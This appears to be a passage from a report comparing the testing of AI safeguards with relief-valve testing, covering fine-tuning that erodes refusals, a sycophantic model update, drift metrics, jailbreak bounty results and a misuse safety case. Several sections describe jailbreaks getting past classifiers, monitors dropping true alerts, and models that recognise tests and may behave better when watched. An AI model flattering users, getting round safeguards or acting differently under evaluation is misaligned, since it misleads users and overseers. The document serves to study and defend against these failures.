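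After sampling, a second stage in Anthropic's system removes common false alarms, and staff then read about 50 cases a week by hand. thezvi notes that this stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but that in two of Anthropic's evaluations it also discarded most of the true positives. A monitor can therefore detect a staged action and still fail to alert anyone. The tester needs to follow each staged action through every step and record where it is dropped.

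### Plain requests and determined attackers

An as-found test can close off some of an attacker's options. Thezvi suspects there is a good chance that people who claim to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers went around them instead of fooling them. If so, they used an unscreened path, which a test on every path would find.

This test cannot show that the classifier would resist someone trying to fool it. The test requests are plain questions, whereas an attacker rewrites a question until a version gets through and then keeps using that version. A miss rate below 0.1% on the tester's questions therefore gives very little information about how often an attacker would succeed.

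Measuring a classifier's resistance to attack requires people or programs that try to break it. Anthropic built an automated system to do this and compared it with bug bounties that paid outsiders for successful attacks on its biological classifiers between April and September 2026. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human attackers had weeks or months.

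## Safeguards that change between tests

A relief valve that opened at 101 psi in March will very probably open near 101 psi in April, because it has the same parts and corrodes slowly. Even in the failure-prone group at Savannah River, a valve that had just passed its test had only about a 0.15% chance of sticking within the next month. Engineers know roughly how fast a passed test loses its value because they have records from thousands of similar valves. The valve gets a new test after a repair.

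A test result for an AI safeguard goes out of date largely because people change the system. Software doesn't rust, so a classifier would block the same requests in ten years as it does today if nobody altered it or its servers. But people alter these systems often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch in ChatGPT, each of which could combine many smaller adjustments.

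### Which old results still count

Suppose a company tests its AI assistant thoroughly in January and finds that the safeguards work. The value of that result in June depends on what has changed since.

| Change since January | What the January result still shows |
|---|---|
| New model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Little about refusals. Results for a separate input classifier still count |
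| Fine-tuning on a customer's data | Little about refusals in that customer's version |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation) | A rough guide to refusals, which needs a rerun |
| New tools, such as web search | Refusals in plain conversation, but not what the model does with the tool |
| Memory (notes kept from earlier conversations) | Behaviour with the memory as it was in January |
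| Classifier version or threshold | Nothing reliable about that classifier. The model's own refusals still count |
| Routing and serving software | Behaviour on the January setup only |
| Unannounced update by the provider | Unknown, because the company can't tell what changed |

An earlier test result remains valid as long as the safeguard and its inputs haven't changed. Replacing the model doesn't affect an input classifier's decisions, but the new model may word its answers in ways that an output classifier handles less well. Refusal training is the safeguard most likely to be affected by model updates, because its effects are stored in the same weights that the developer changes to improve the model in other ways.

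Even a short instruction in the system prompt can affect how well a model performs. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it withdrew the instruction four days after release. The drop was in coding quality, not safety, but refusals also depend on the system prompt.

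Another fault in the same tool deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews and several kinds of automated test failed to catch it. A tester who opened a fresh conversation for each request would not have found it.

A good test needs many fresh conversations as well as long, interrupted ones, because a single conversation can easily miss a routing fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so at the 0.8% stage a tester who sent 100 requests in one conversation would probably have reached only correct servers. Sending them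 in 100 separate conversations would have given a 55% chance of reaching a wrong one.

Memory can change an assistant without anyone releasing an update. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI agents that save notes, skills or procedures from earlier tasks, and reports that experience from harmless tasks can make these agents less safe. A note that does no damage when an agent reads it once may become dangerous when the agent later treats it as a standing instruction. Deleting the note may not undo the damage if the agent has already built a procedure on it, and Chen and colleagues found little research on how to repair such damage.

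### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

The clearest evidence that a harmless change can damage a safeguard comes from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful instructions. A second model, acting as judge, gave 31.8% of the replies the worst possible score for harmfulness. When the researchers mixed 250 examples of safe behaviour into the training data, the figure fell to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples brought no further improvement, with the figure at 22.1%.

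Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight openly available chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions, most of them from a short training run on 1,600 examples. They then sent each version 288 harmful requests and had another model judge whether the version complied. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

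How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the training data. Among the briefly trained versions of the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21, while medical exam questions weakened them in none. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, weakened them in three, all versions of one model. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34 to 59% after the same short training on general instructions or coding tasks.

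Developers may not be able to approve certain datasets as safe and skip the test. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B, but the same model kept its refusals after GSM8K in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. Differences in training settings or test requests may explain the conflict. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a training method that preserves the internal structure behind refusals, and this method kept the models much safer.

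Approving a whole training procedure would not work either. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Compliance typically differed by 5 points between runs, and in one case by 26. For four of the 40 combinations in the low-compute training runs, some runs crossed the 10-point line and others did not. A developer therefore has to test each fine-tuned model separately, unlike a valve maker, who can learn something about a batch by testing a sample.

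The models were fairly small, and the researchers added no examples of refusals to the training data. A large developer updating its own model would normally include safety training and test the result. The 84 failures in 138 are therefore a warning to companies that customise a model and rely on its original safety tests, not an estimate for every update.

### An update that passed its checks

OpenAI had tested the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Before release, the model had done well on OpenAI's stored test questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

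None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so the update could pass every formal check despite being sycophantic. Researchers at the company were already studying related problems, but their work had not become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Testing changes one at a time can't reveal such a problem. Five changes allow 26 combinations of two or more, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The developer can at least test the exact combination it plans to release, though this helps only if the test covers the fault.

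OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it was clear that the update had made the model more sycophantic, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce this. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI recovered quickly, but sycophancy is easy for users to see. If the update had made the model answer one rare kind of weapons question, two days of monitoring might well have missed the change.

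### Updates that nobody announces

A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not know when to retest. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists "instability under change" among six risks for software in fields such as clinical research. A new version of the model, or an edit to a document the product consults, can change the product's answers while the company's own code stays the same.

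In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried to measure such changes from the customer's side. They wrote 25 programming prompts on login functions, data checks and structured output, and entered them by hand into the web versions of seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Login and database code stayed stable, but tasks that required a strict data format varied from model to model. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which the researchers took as a sign of an unannounced change.

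That last result is weak evidence. If a model's code randomly fails a test 10% of the time, there is a 24% chance of seeing five clean runs one day and at least one failure in five runs the next, even without an update. The study also compared models of different sizes, which would be expected to behave differently. Chishti and colleagues call their work exploratory and acknowledge that randomness could explain changes in behaviour. To distinguish an update from chance, a company would need far more runs, ideally at regular times over many weeks.

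Providers could largely solve this problem by giving each version a fixed name and keeping it available. The customer could then test a new version before switching. But a fixed name for the weights would not cover changes to classifiers, routing or other software unless the provider included those in the version.

### The arithmetic of change

Suppose that each change to a system breaks a safeguard with probability *q*, and that the developer makes *u* changes a year. If the breaks are independent and nobody notices them between tests, the failure rate is

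*λ* = *qu*

Suppose, for illustration only, that each change has a 0.5% chance (*q*) of breaking the safeguard and the developer makes 100 changes a year (*u*). The failure rate *λ* is then 0.5 a year, about 28 times the rate for Savannah River's failure-prone valves. To match those valves while making as many changes, the developer could break the safeguard only once in about 5,700 changes.

At such a high failure rate, the relief-valve formula *λT*/2 overstates PFDavg for long intervals because it counts repeat failures of a safeguard that has already broken. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*))/(*λT*), which gives 21% for a yearly test instead of 25%.

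| Testing | PFDavg | Average time out of action per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every year | 21% | 78 days |
| Full test every month | 2% | 7 to 8 days |
| Full test every day | 0.07% | 6 hours |
| Test of each change before release, with 90% coverage, plus a full test every year | 2.5% | 9 days |

In the last row, the test before release catches nine in ten breaks, which leaves *λ* at 0.05 a year. The breaks it misses remain until the next full test, on average half a year later. Running the full test monthly instead of yearly would lower PFDavg to 0.2%.

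The daily figure assumes a test that finds every kind of break, which would be hard to build and expensive to run. If the daily test has 90% coverage and a full test is run only once a year, PFDavg is again about 2.5%. The same limit applies to partial tests of shutdown valves.

A developer cannot easily measure its own *q*. If it tests 100 changes fully and finds no break, the true value could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/*n* rule. To show that *q* is probably below 0.5%, it would need about 600 changes without a break, which would take six years at this pace, and by then both the model and the changes being made to it would be different.

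Changes also differ in *q*, so the developer should multiply *q* by *u* for each kind of change and add the results. If the developer fine-tunes its model once a year without precautions, and 84 in 138 is a fair guess at the risk, that one change adds 0.61 to *λ*, while the 100 small changes add 0.5. The developer would gain more from fixing how it fine-tunes than from making its other changes perfectly safe.

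### Regression tests, staged release and rollback

The usual defence is a regression test, a fixed set of cases that developers rerun after a change to see whether it broke anything that had worked. Chishti and colleagues recommend that companies write down what the model must do, group the test cases by risk and set a pass mark for each group. In one of their examples, 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may violate the security rules. A new version that misses any mark goes to review before the company adopts it.

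Setting a separate pass mark for each area is worth the extra work. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning did more damage in some areas, such as malware and fraud, than in others. In a test with 100 requests in each of eleven areas, misses might rise from 1 to 15 for malware but fall from 2 to 1 in each of the other ten. The total would rise only from 21 to 25, which looks like noise even though the model has become much worse at refusing to write malware.

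A regression test has two main weaknesses. It covers only the failures its designers thought of, as OpenAI discovered, and Chishti and colleagues had no systematic way to judge how much their own prompts covered. It also can't block an update a provider makes without notice. The customer can only discover the change afterwards and switch to another model, if it has kept one ready.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users first. This limits the harm if something is wrong, but may reveal little about safeguards. If a service receives 20 dangerous requests of some kind each day and sends 1% of its traffic to the new version for a day, the chance that the new version receives even one of those requests is only 18%. Somebody would still have to notice if the safeguard failed. The developer should therefore send its own test requests to the new version during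 this stage.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works better for AI than for valves, because a developer can restore last week's model exactly but nobody can undo a valve's corrosion. The old test results then apply again, provided that the rest of the system is also as it was. That condition can fail, as it did in the 2025 incidents, when Anthropic removed a temporary fix from the previous December because it believed it had solved the underlying problem. The fix had been hiding a deeper fault, which then began to affect users.

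### Measuring drift between versions

A pass mark based on the overall miss rate can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each refuse 980 of 1,000 harmful requests, but the new version answers 15 that the old one refused and refuses 15 that the old one answered. The miss rate stays at 2%, so it doesn't reveal the 15 requests that the model no longer refuses.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend a drift statistic that would reveal this. It is the probability that two consecutive versions treat the same request differently:

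*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with it, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. In the example, *D* is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. *D* does not distinguish improvements from losses, so someone has to read the 30 cases. Abbas and colleagues suggest testing each update on fresh requests as well as a fixed set.

*D* can also be zero when something has gone wrong. If both versions answer a borderline chemistry question but the new one adds the dangerous details, both outcomes are "answered". Abbas and colleagues therefore also check the content of the answers.

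Randomness can make a safeguard appear to have changed when it hasn't. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, two runs of the same version will give different results 9.5% of the time. The developer should first compare the old version with itself to measure this difference, then look for drift above that level.

### Certified limits on updates

A mathematical proof could in principle replace some retesting. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) starts with a requirement, for example that a hate-speech classifier must judge at least 90% of a certain kind of text correctly. The paper's program then looks for a range for each weight such that every combination of weights within those ranges meets the requirement. It checks this by calculating, layer by layer, the lowest and highest outputs the ranges could produce.

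After that, anyone may retrain the classifier on any data by any method. If training pushes a weight out of its range, the program moves it to the nearest end of the range. For example, if a weight's range is 0.45 to 0.58 and training raises it to 0.63, the program sets it to 0.58. The guarantee covers every future update that stays within the ranges, so the developer doesn't have to retest that requirement after each one.

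The calculation uses a limited number of examples, so the developer must add a margin for sampling error. By the paper's formula, 1,000 random examples require a margin of 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 10,000 require 1.2 points. Certifying a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 1.5 million examples, even if the worst case contained no misses.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small network that reads handwritten digits, on the last layer of an image classifier, and on single-layer text classifiers built on top of larger language models. It generally performed about as well as methods without a guarantee. In deeper networks, however, the calculated bounds become so loose that the early layers can hardly change.

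The method could therefore suit a small classifier on top of a fixed model sooner than refusal training in a large model. Its guarantee would no longer hold if a provider replaced the underlying model. The guarantee also concerns average accuracy on one kind of text, so it does not cover an attacker who writes something unusual. The method also can't detect a routing fault that bypasses the classifier.

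### Which events should trigger a full test

Since developers can't run every test after every change, they need a rule for when to run the long ones. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government institute that tests advanced models, suggests three kinds of event:

- A model does better than any earlier model on general tests of ability, during training or in service.
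- The developer makes a significant change after release, such as a major update, a new tool, fine-tuning for a special field or a longer limit on input.
- Someone outside the company finds a new way to get more out of the model or to get around its safeguards.

The last event is easy to overlook because the system itself has not changed. A plant owner has no similar reason to retest a valve, since valves don't face attackers who learn new techniques from each other.

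The list depends on what counts as "significant". OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later concluded that no launch should count as small. If a developer judges changes by how large they look, the most dangerous changes may be the ones that look too minor for a full test.

Time is the other constraint. UK AISI estimated that its lightest, automated tests would take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that its most thorough tests could take several weeks. A developer that makes 100 changes a year makes one every three or four days. The practical approach is to run a short automated test for every change, and a thorough test both on a fixed schedule and after the listed events. The fixed schedule is needed because people may not recognise an event that should trigger a test.

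### Models that learn in service

All these methods assume that a version stays the same long enough for someone to test it. This is true of most AI models, because their weights are fixed between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) discusses models that keep learning from their users. In one hypothetical example, a coding assistant refuses some security questions. Users object that they are professionals, and most of them are. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies its users, it may gradually stop refusing, even though nobody has attacked it.

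In January 2026 the Initiative thought that frontier models were still far from learning in this way, but at least one product has come fairly close. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes retraining a coding model on live interactions with users and producing a new version every five hours. That pace would produce about 1,750 versions a year, and by the end of a three-week expert test, the tested version would be about 100 versions out of date.

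An automated test can still fit into the five hours between versions, but the developer should compare each new version with the last one that passed a full test, not only with the one before it. If the refusal rate falls by 0.02 percentage points with each version, no comparison of consecutive versions will detect the change, yet the loss adds up to about 3 points in a month. The *λ* = *qu* model also fails for slow drift of this kind, because it treats each change as a separate chance of failure. The drift is more like corrosion, but nobody has years of records on how fast it proceeds.

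The Initiative suggests several responses, including a limit on how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested, with an automatic retest if it exceeds that limit. This requires a measure of distance that reflects safety. The size of the change in the weights would be a poor measure, because 1,600 harmless examples did so much damage in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

Another suggestion is to keep the parts that learn separate from the parts that make the system safe. Abbas and colleagues similarly propose storing new facts and preferences in a memory outside the model, where the operator can correct or delete them, and changing the weights only occasionally, after regression tests. The simplest version of this idea is a separate classifier that does not learn in service. It gives less protection against a memory that becomes unsafe.

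The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned, and continuous certification, in which regulators monitor the model instead of approving it once. Logs would help investigators find out when a fault appeared and which version to restore. However, a model that learns from all its traffic will also learn from continuous tests. The tester's private record of test requests could be used to remove those requests from the training data.

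The Initiative hopes that researchers will be able to check a model's internal workings after every update, which might be faster than testing its behaviour. Experiments by Cao and colleagues show both the promise and the danger of this approach. The team built probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted one to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

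The probe worked almost perfectly at the end of the user's request in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was still detectable inside the models, but they no longer acted on it. In the damaged models, the probe's readings changed much more just before the answer began, and at that point it typically missed 39% of harmful requests. A developer who placed the probe only at the end of the request would have passed all 84 models whose refusals had weakened.

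## Attackers who look for weak points and models that recognise tests

When a technician tests a valve on a stand, everyone assumes that it will respond to rising pressure as it would in the plant. The assumption is nearly right, because steam in the plant isn't directed at a valve's weak point and a valve doesn't open more readily on a stand. Savannah River allowed only a 1.4% chance of error.

People who want a forbidden answer look for requests that will get past an AI safeguard, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

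### Why a pass rate does not predict an attack

Suppose a classifier misses 0.1% of the requests in a large test. An attacker who sends random rewordings of one question, each with the same 0.1% chance of getting through, has an even chance of success after about 700 attempts and a 95% chance after 3,000. A program can send that many in an afternoon unless the operator closes the account. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. If the wording that succeeds also works for other questions, the classifier then misses nearly everything they send, even though the 0.1% measured in the test may still be accurate.

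A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for most questions in a dangerous field, so an attacker needs only one.

Fixed test sets are still a cheap way to find the better of two designs. Cunningham and colleagues compared designs for their classifiers this way, using about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks and leaving out anyone whose attacks they had used in training. To learn how well the finished system would hold up, they paid people to attack it.

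A safeguard can also weaken while nothing in it changes. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak online on Tuesday, the classifier gives much less protection on Wednesday, with the same weights on the same servers. A regression test would still pass, because its cases are the same too. For valves, the nearest equivalent would be every valve of one model, in every plant, sticking on the same night. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* expects both new methods and more people trying them after a model's release. (The institute is the British body also known as UK AISI.)

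Testers therefore often measure how much effort an attack takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time also varied by subject, with attacks taking 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures the attacker's cost in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its test of four leading models under identical conditions. The testers broke the safeguards of two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for under $300 each. They found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000.

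Hours and dollars are less reliable units than psi because they depend on the attacker's skill and tools. They also measure only the effort of the first discovery, and the next person may be able to copy the result in a minute.

### A safety case built on effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could use such measurements to decide whether to release a system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. In this example, a novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and must work on the project for more than two weeks to have any chance of success.

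The developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them. For each member of the team, the developer plots requests answered against hours spent. One person might get 2 of 50 requests answered after 10 hours and 5 after 40. An answer counts in full only if it is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards.

Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer tests them separately. It tells red-team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team tries to open new accounts to find out how much time to add. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to cover longer efforts.

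The next step converts lost time into risk. If novices make *a* attempts a year and each success causes damage *D*, the expected damage per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*. Safeguards enter only as a delay. Without them, a novice who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. With them, the same progress takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, which the developer reads from the red team's curves:

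*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ᵤ(*r*/*Q*)

The subscripts stand for the safeguarded and the unprotected model. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose ten novices try each year. Eight give up after 30 days and two after 90, and every day of useful work requires two more days of getting around the safeguards. The two who last 90 days then get as much done as they would have in 30 days without safeguards. The eight who stop after 30 days get only 10 days' worth done, which is less than the two-week minimum.

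| | Chance of success in 30 days | Chance of success in 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0 | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.5% | 2% | 0.08 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0 | 0.5% | 0.01 |

The assistant's added risk is the difference from the first row. The assistant causes about one extra success every 13 years without safeguards and one every 125 years with them. Whether that risk is low enough depends on *D* and on the limit the developer has set.

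Clymer and colleagues then add three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps the red team working after release, with months to search for jailbreaks and a budget to buy them on black markets. If the risk is forecast to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Anthropic has since taken a step that resembles the first policy. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep pace.

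### Reaction time in place of a test interval

The paper acknowledges that one month is an arbitrary figure, but there is reasoning behind it. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Novices still need weeks or months to finish what they are doing, so the risk takes three months to cross the limit. A developer that reacts within one month therefore acts in time.

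This gives a rule for how often to test. Call the delay between a jailbreak's appearance and unacceptable risk *L*, the time needed for a correction *C*, and the interval between tests *T*. In the worst case the jailbreak appears just after a test, so the developer is safe only if

*T* + *C* < *L*

With *L* at three months and *C* at one, tests could be almost two months apart if each test were certain to find the jailbreak. If a monthly test has only a 50% chance of finding it, two in a row will both miss it one time in four. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation instead, for example through a bug bounty, because they think it is hard to predict what attackers will discover between tests.

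The safety case also has a different goal from a valve's test interval. An owner who aims for a PFDavg of 1% accepts that the valve will be stuck 1% of the time. The safety case is meant to keep the forecast risk below a limit at every moment, including the month it takes to react. This approach works only for slow harms. If a jailbreak let somebody cause a disaster in three days, *L* would be three days and monthly corrections would not help. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

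A case from June 2026 shows how fast a developer can react. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. According to a source quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to withdraw it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check nationalities in real time. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The shutdown took hours and the repair less than three weeks, so both would have fitted within the month.

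It is unclear whether the emergency was real. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything the report had demonstrated. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The new classifier used for the repair also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

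A valve shop can settle such a dispute with one number, the ratio of opening pressure to set pressure, but jailbreaks have no agreed scale. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

### The premises that carry the argument

The formulas are the easy part of the safety case. Its conclusion depends on several premises, and the calculated risk could be far too low if any of them is false:

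- Novices following the route under study are the only serious danger.
- The test requests resemble those that novices would send.
- The red team is more skilled than the novices, at least as well equipped, and motivated to succeed.
- The model behaves in tests as it does in use.
- The safeguards stay in place, and the developer corrects problems within the month.

Clymer and colleagues support the last of these with the developer's own commitments and the judgement that outsiders probably cannot remove the safeguards. But Anthropic's eleven-month gap on the contractor platforms arose without any outsider's involvement.

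The numbers are also uncertain, because experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. The paper describes its own calculation as a toy model. The calculation is still more useful than a pass rate alone, since a critic can see which estimate to dispute.

### What paid attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues provide some of the best public evidence on the red team's part of the argument. Participants in a bounty programme tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

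| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final system were no better than the first one in the table, attackers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. They found no universal jailbreak in the 1,736 hours, which by the 3/*n* rule is compatible with a rate as high as one for every 580 hours of similar effort, or about 14 weeks of full-time work.

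"Similar effort" is an important condition. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but expert attackers outside the programme found some using automated tools and considerable effort. The zero in the table therefore reflected who took part as well as how good the classifier was. This is tolerable in the safety case as long as the experts keep these jailbreaks private. If they publish them, novices can use them without the same skill, which is why Clymer and colleagues want the red team to search the internet for jailbreaks as well as invent them.

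### What government testers found

Government testers have been among the most successful attackers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both tested several versions of the company's classifiers before release and kept testing afterwards, finding vulnerabilities at both stages. Anthropic patched some of them, but it redesigned the safeguards after one universal jailbreak because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks.

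Anthropic gave the testers models without safeguards, internal documents and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. A criminal would lack this help, so the testers' success does not show how long an outsider would need. But it shows the developer where the weak points are before an outsider finds them, much as a valve shop learns more by taking a valve apart than by watching it open.

Access of this kind also makes a good result more convincing. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe class.

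The AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. A valve inspector expects nearly every valve to pass, whereas these testers normally break the system, so the useful findings are how long that took and what it exposed.

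The testing is voluntary and may be shrinking. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get access to either company's new models.

### Models that recognise tests

Clymer and colleagues also had to assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. In 2025 they thought it unlikely that a model would have goals that led it to help novices cause mass harm, and they argued that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. The first reason still seems sound, but the second is weaker now because newer models are better at recognising tests.

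Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a real task or an assessment, and turned the answers into a score. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

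The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best. Part of the result may come from the mix of transcripts, since agent sessions made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the tests. However, a rule that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would score 0.60, much lower than the models did.

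An ability to recognise tests does harm only if the model acts on it. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it takes a situation for a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises a share *h* of tests and mistakes a share *f* of real use for tests, then

real failure rate / measured failure rate = (1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*)

A model that distinguishes tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89 could recognise roughly 80% of tests while mistaking 20% of real use for tests. If it misbehaved in 10% of the cases it took for real use and never in those it took for tests, testers would see misbehaviour in 2% of cases and users in 8%, four times as often. If recognition improved to 95% with 5% mistakes, the real rate would be 19 times the measured one. Running more tests would make the measured rate more precise but would not close this gap.

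It is less clear whether current models behave like this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its replies. In 43% of the transcripts, investigators found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed, which readers would need to know to correct the other results.

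A model that recognises a test might refuse a harmful request because it expects to be graded, or comply because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour, so the evidence for a connection is not limited to what models write about tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model because the model so often wrote that it was in a test. A model that recognised tests without writing that it did would be harder to deal with, since the evaluator would have no reason to decline.

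### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an earlier example of a device that recognised when it was being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in the cars to detect official emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position. The software ran the full emission controls during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars had passed laboratory tests for years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

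Testing more often in the same laboratory would have produced more passes, because the official test followed a published schedule of speeds on rollers and was easy to recognise. AI tests can have similar giveaways, such as tidy wording, an implausible story or a question with one checkable answer.

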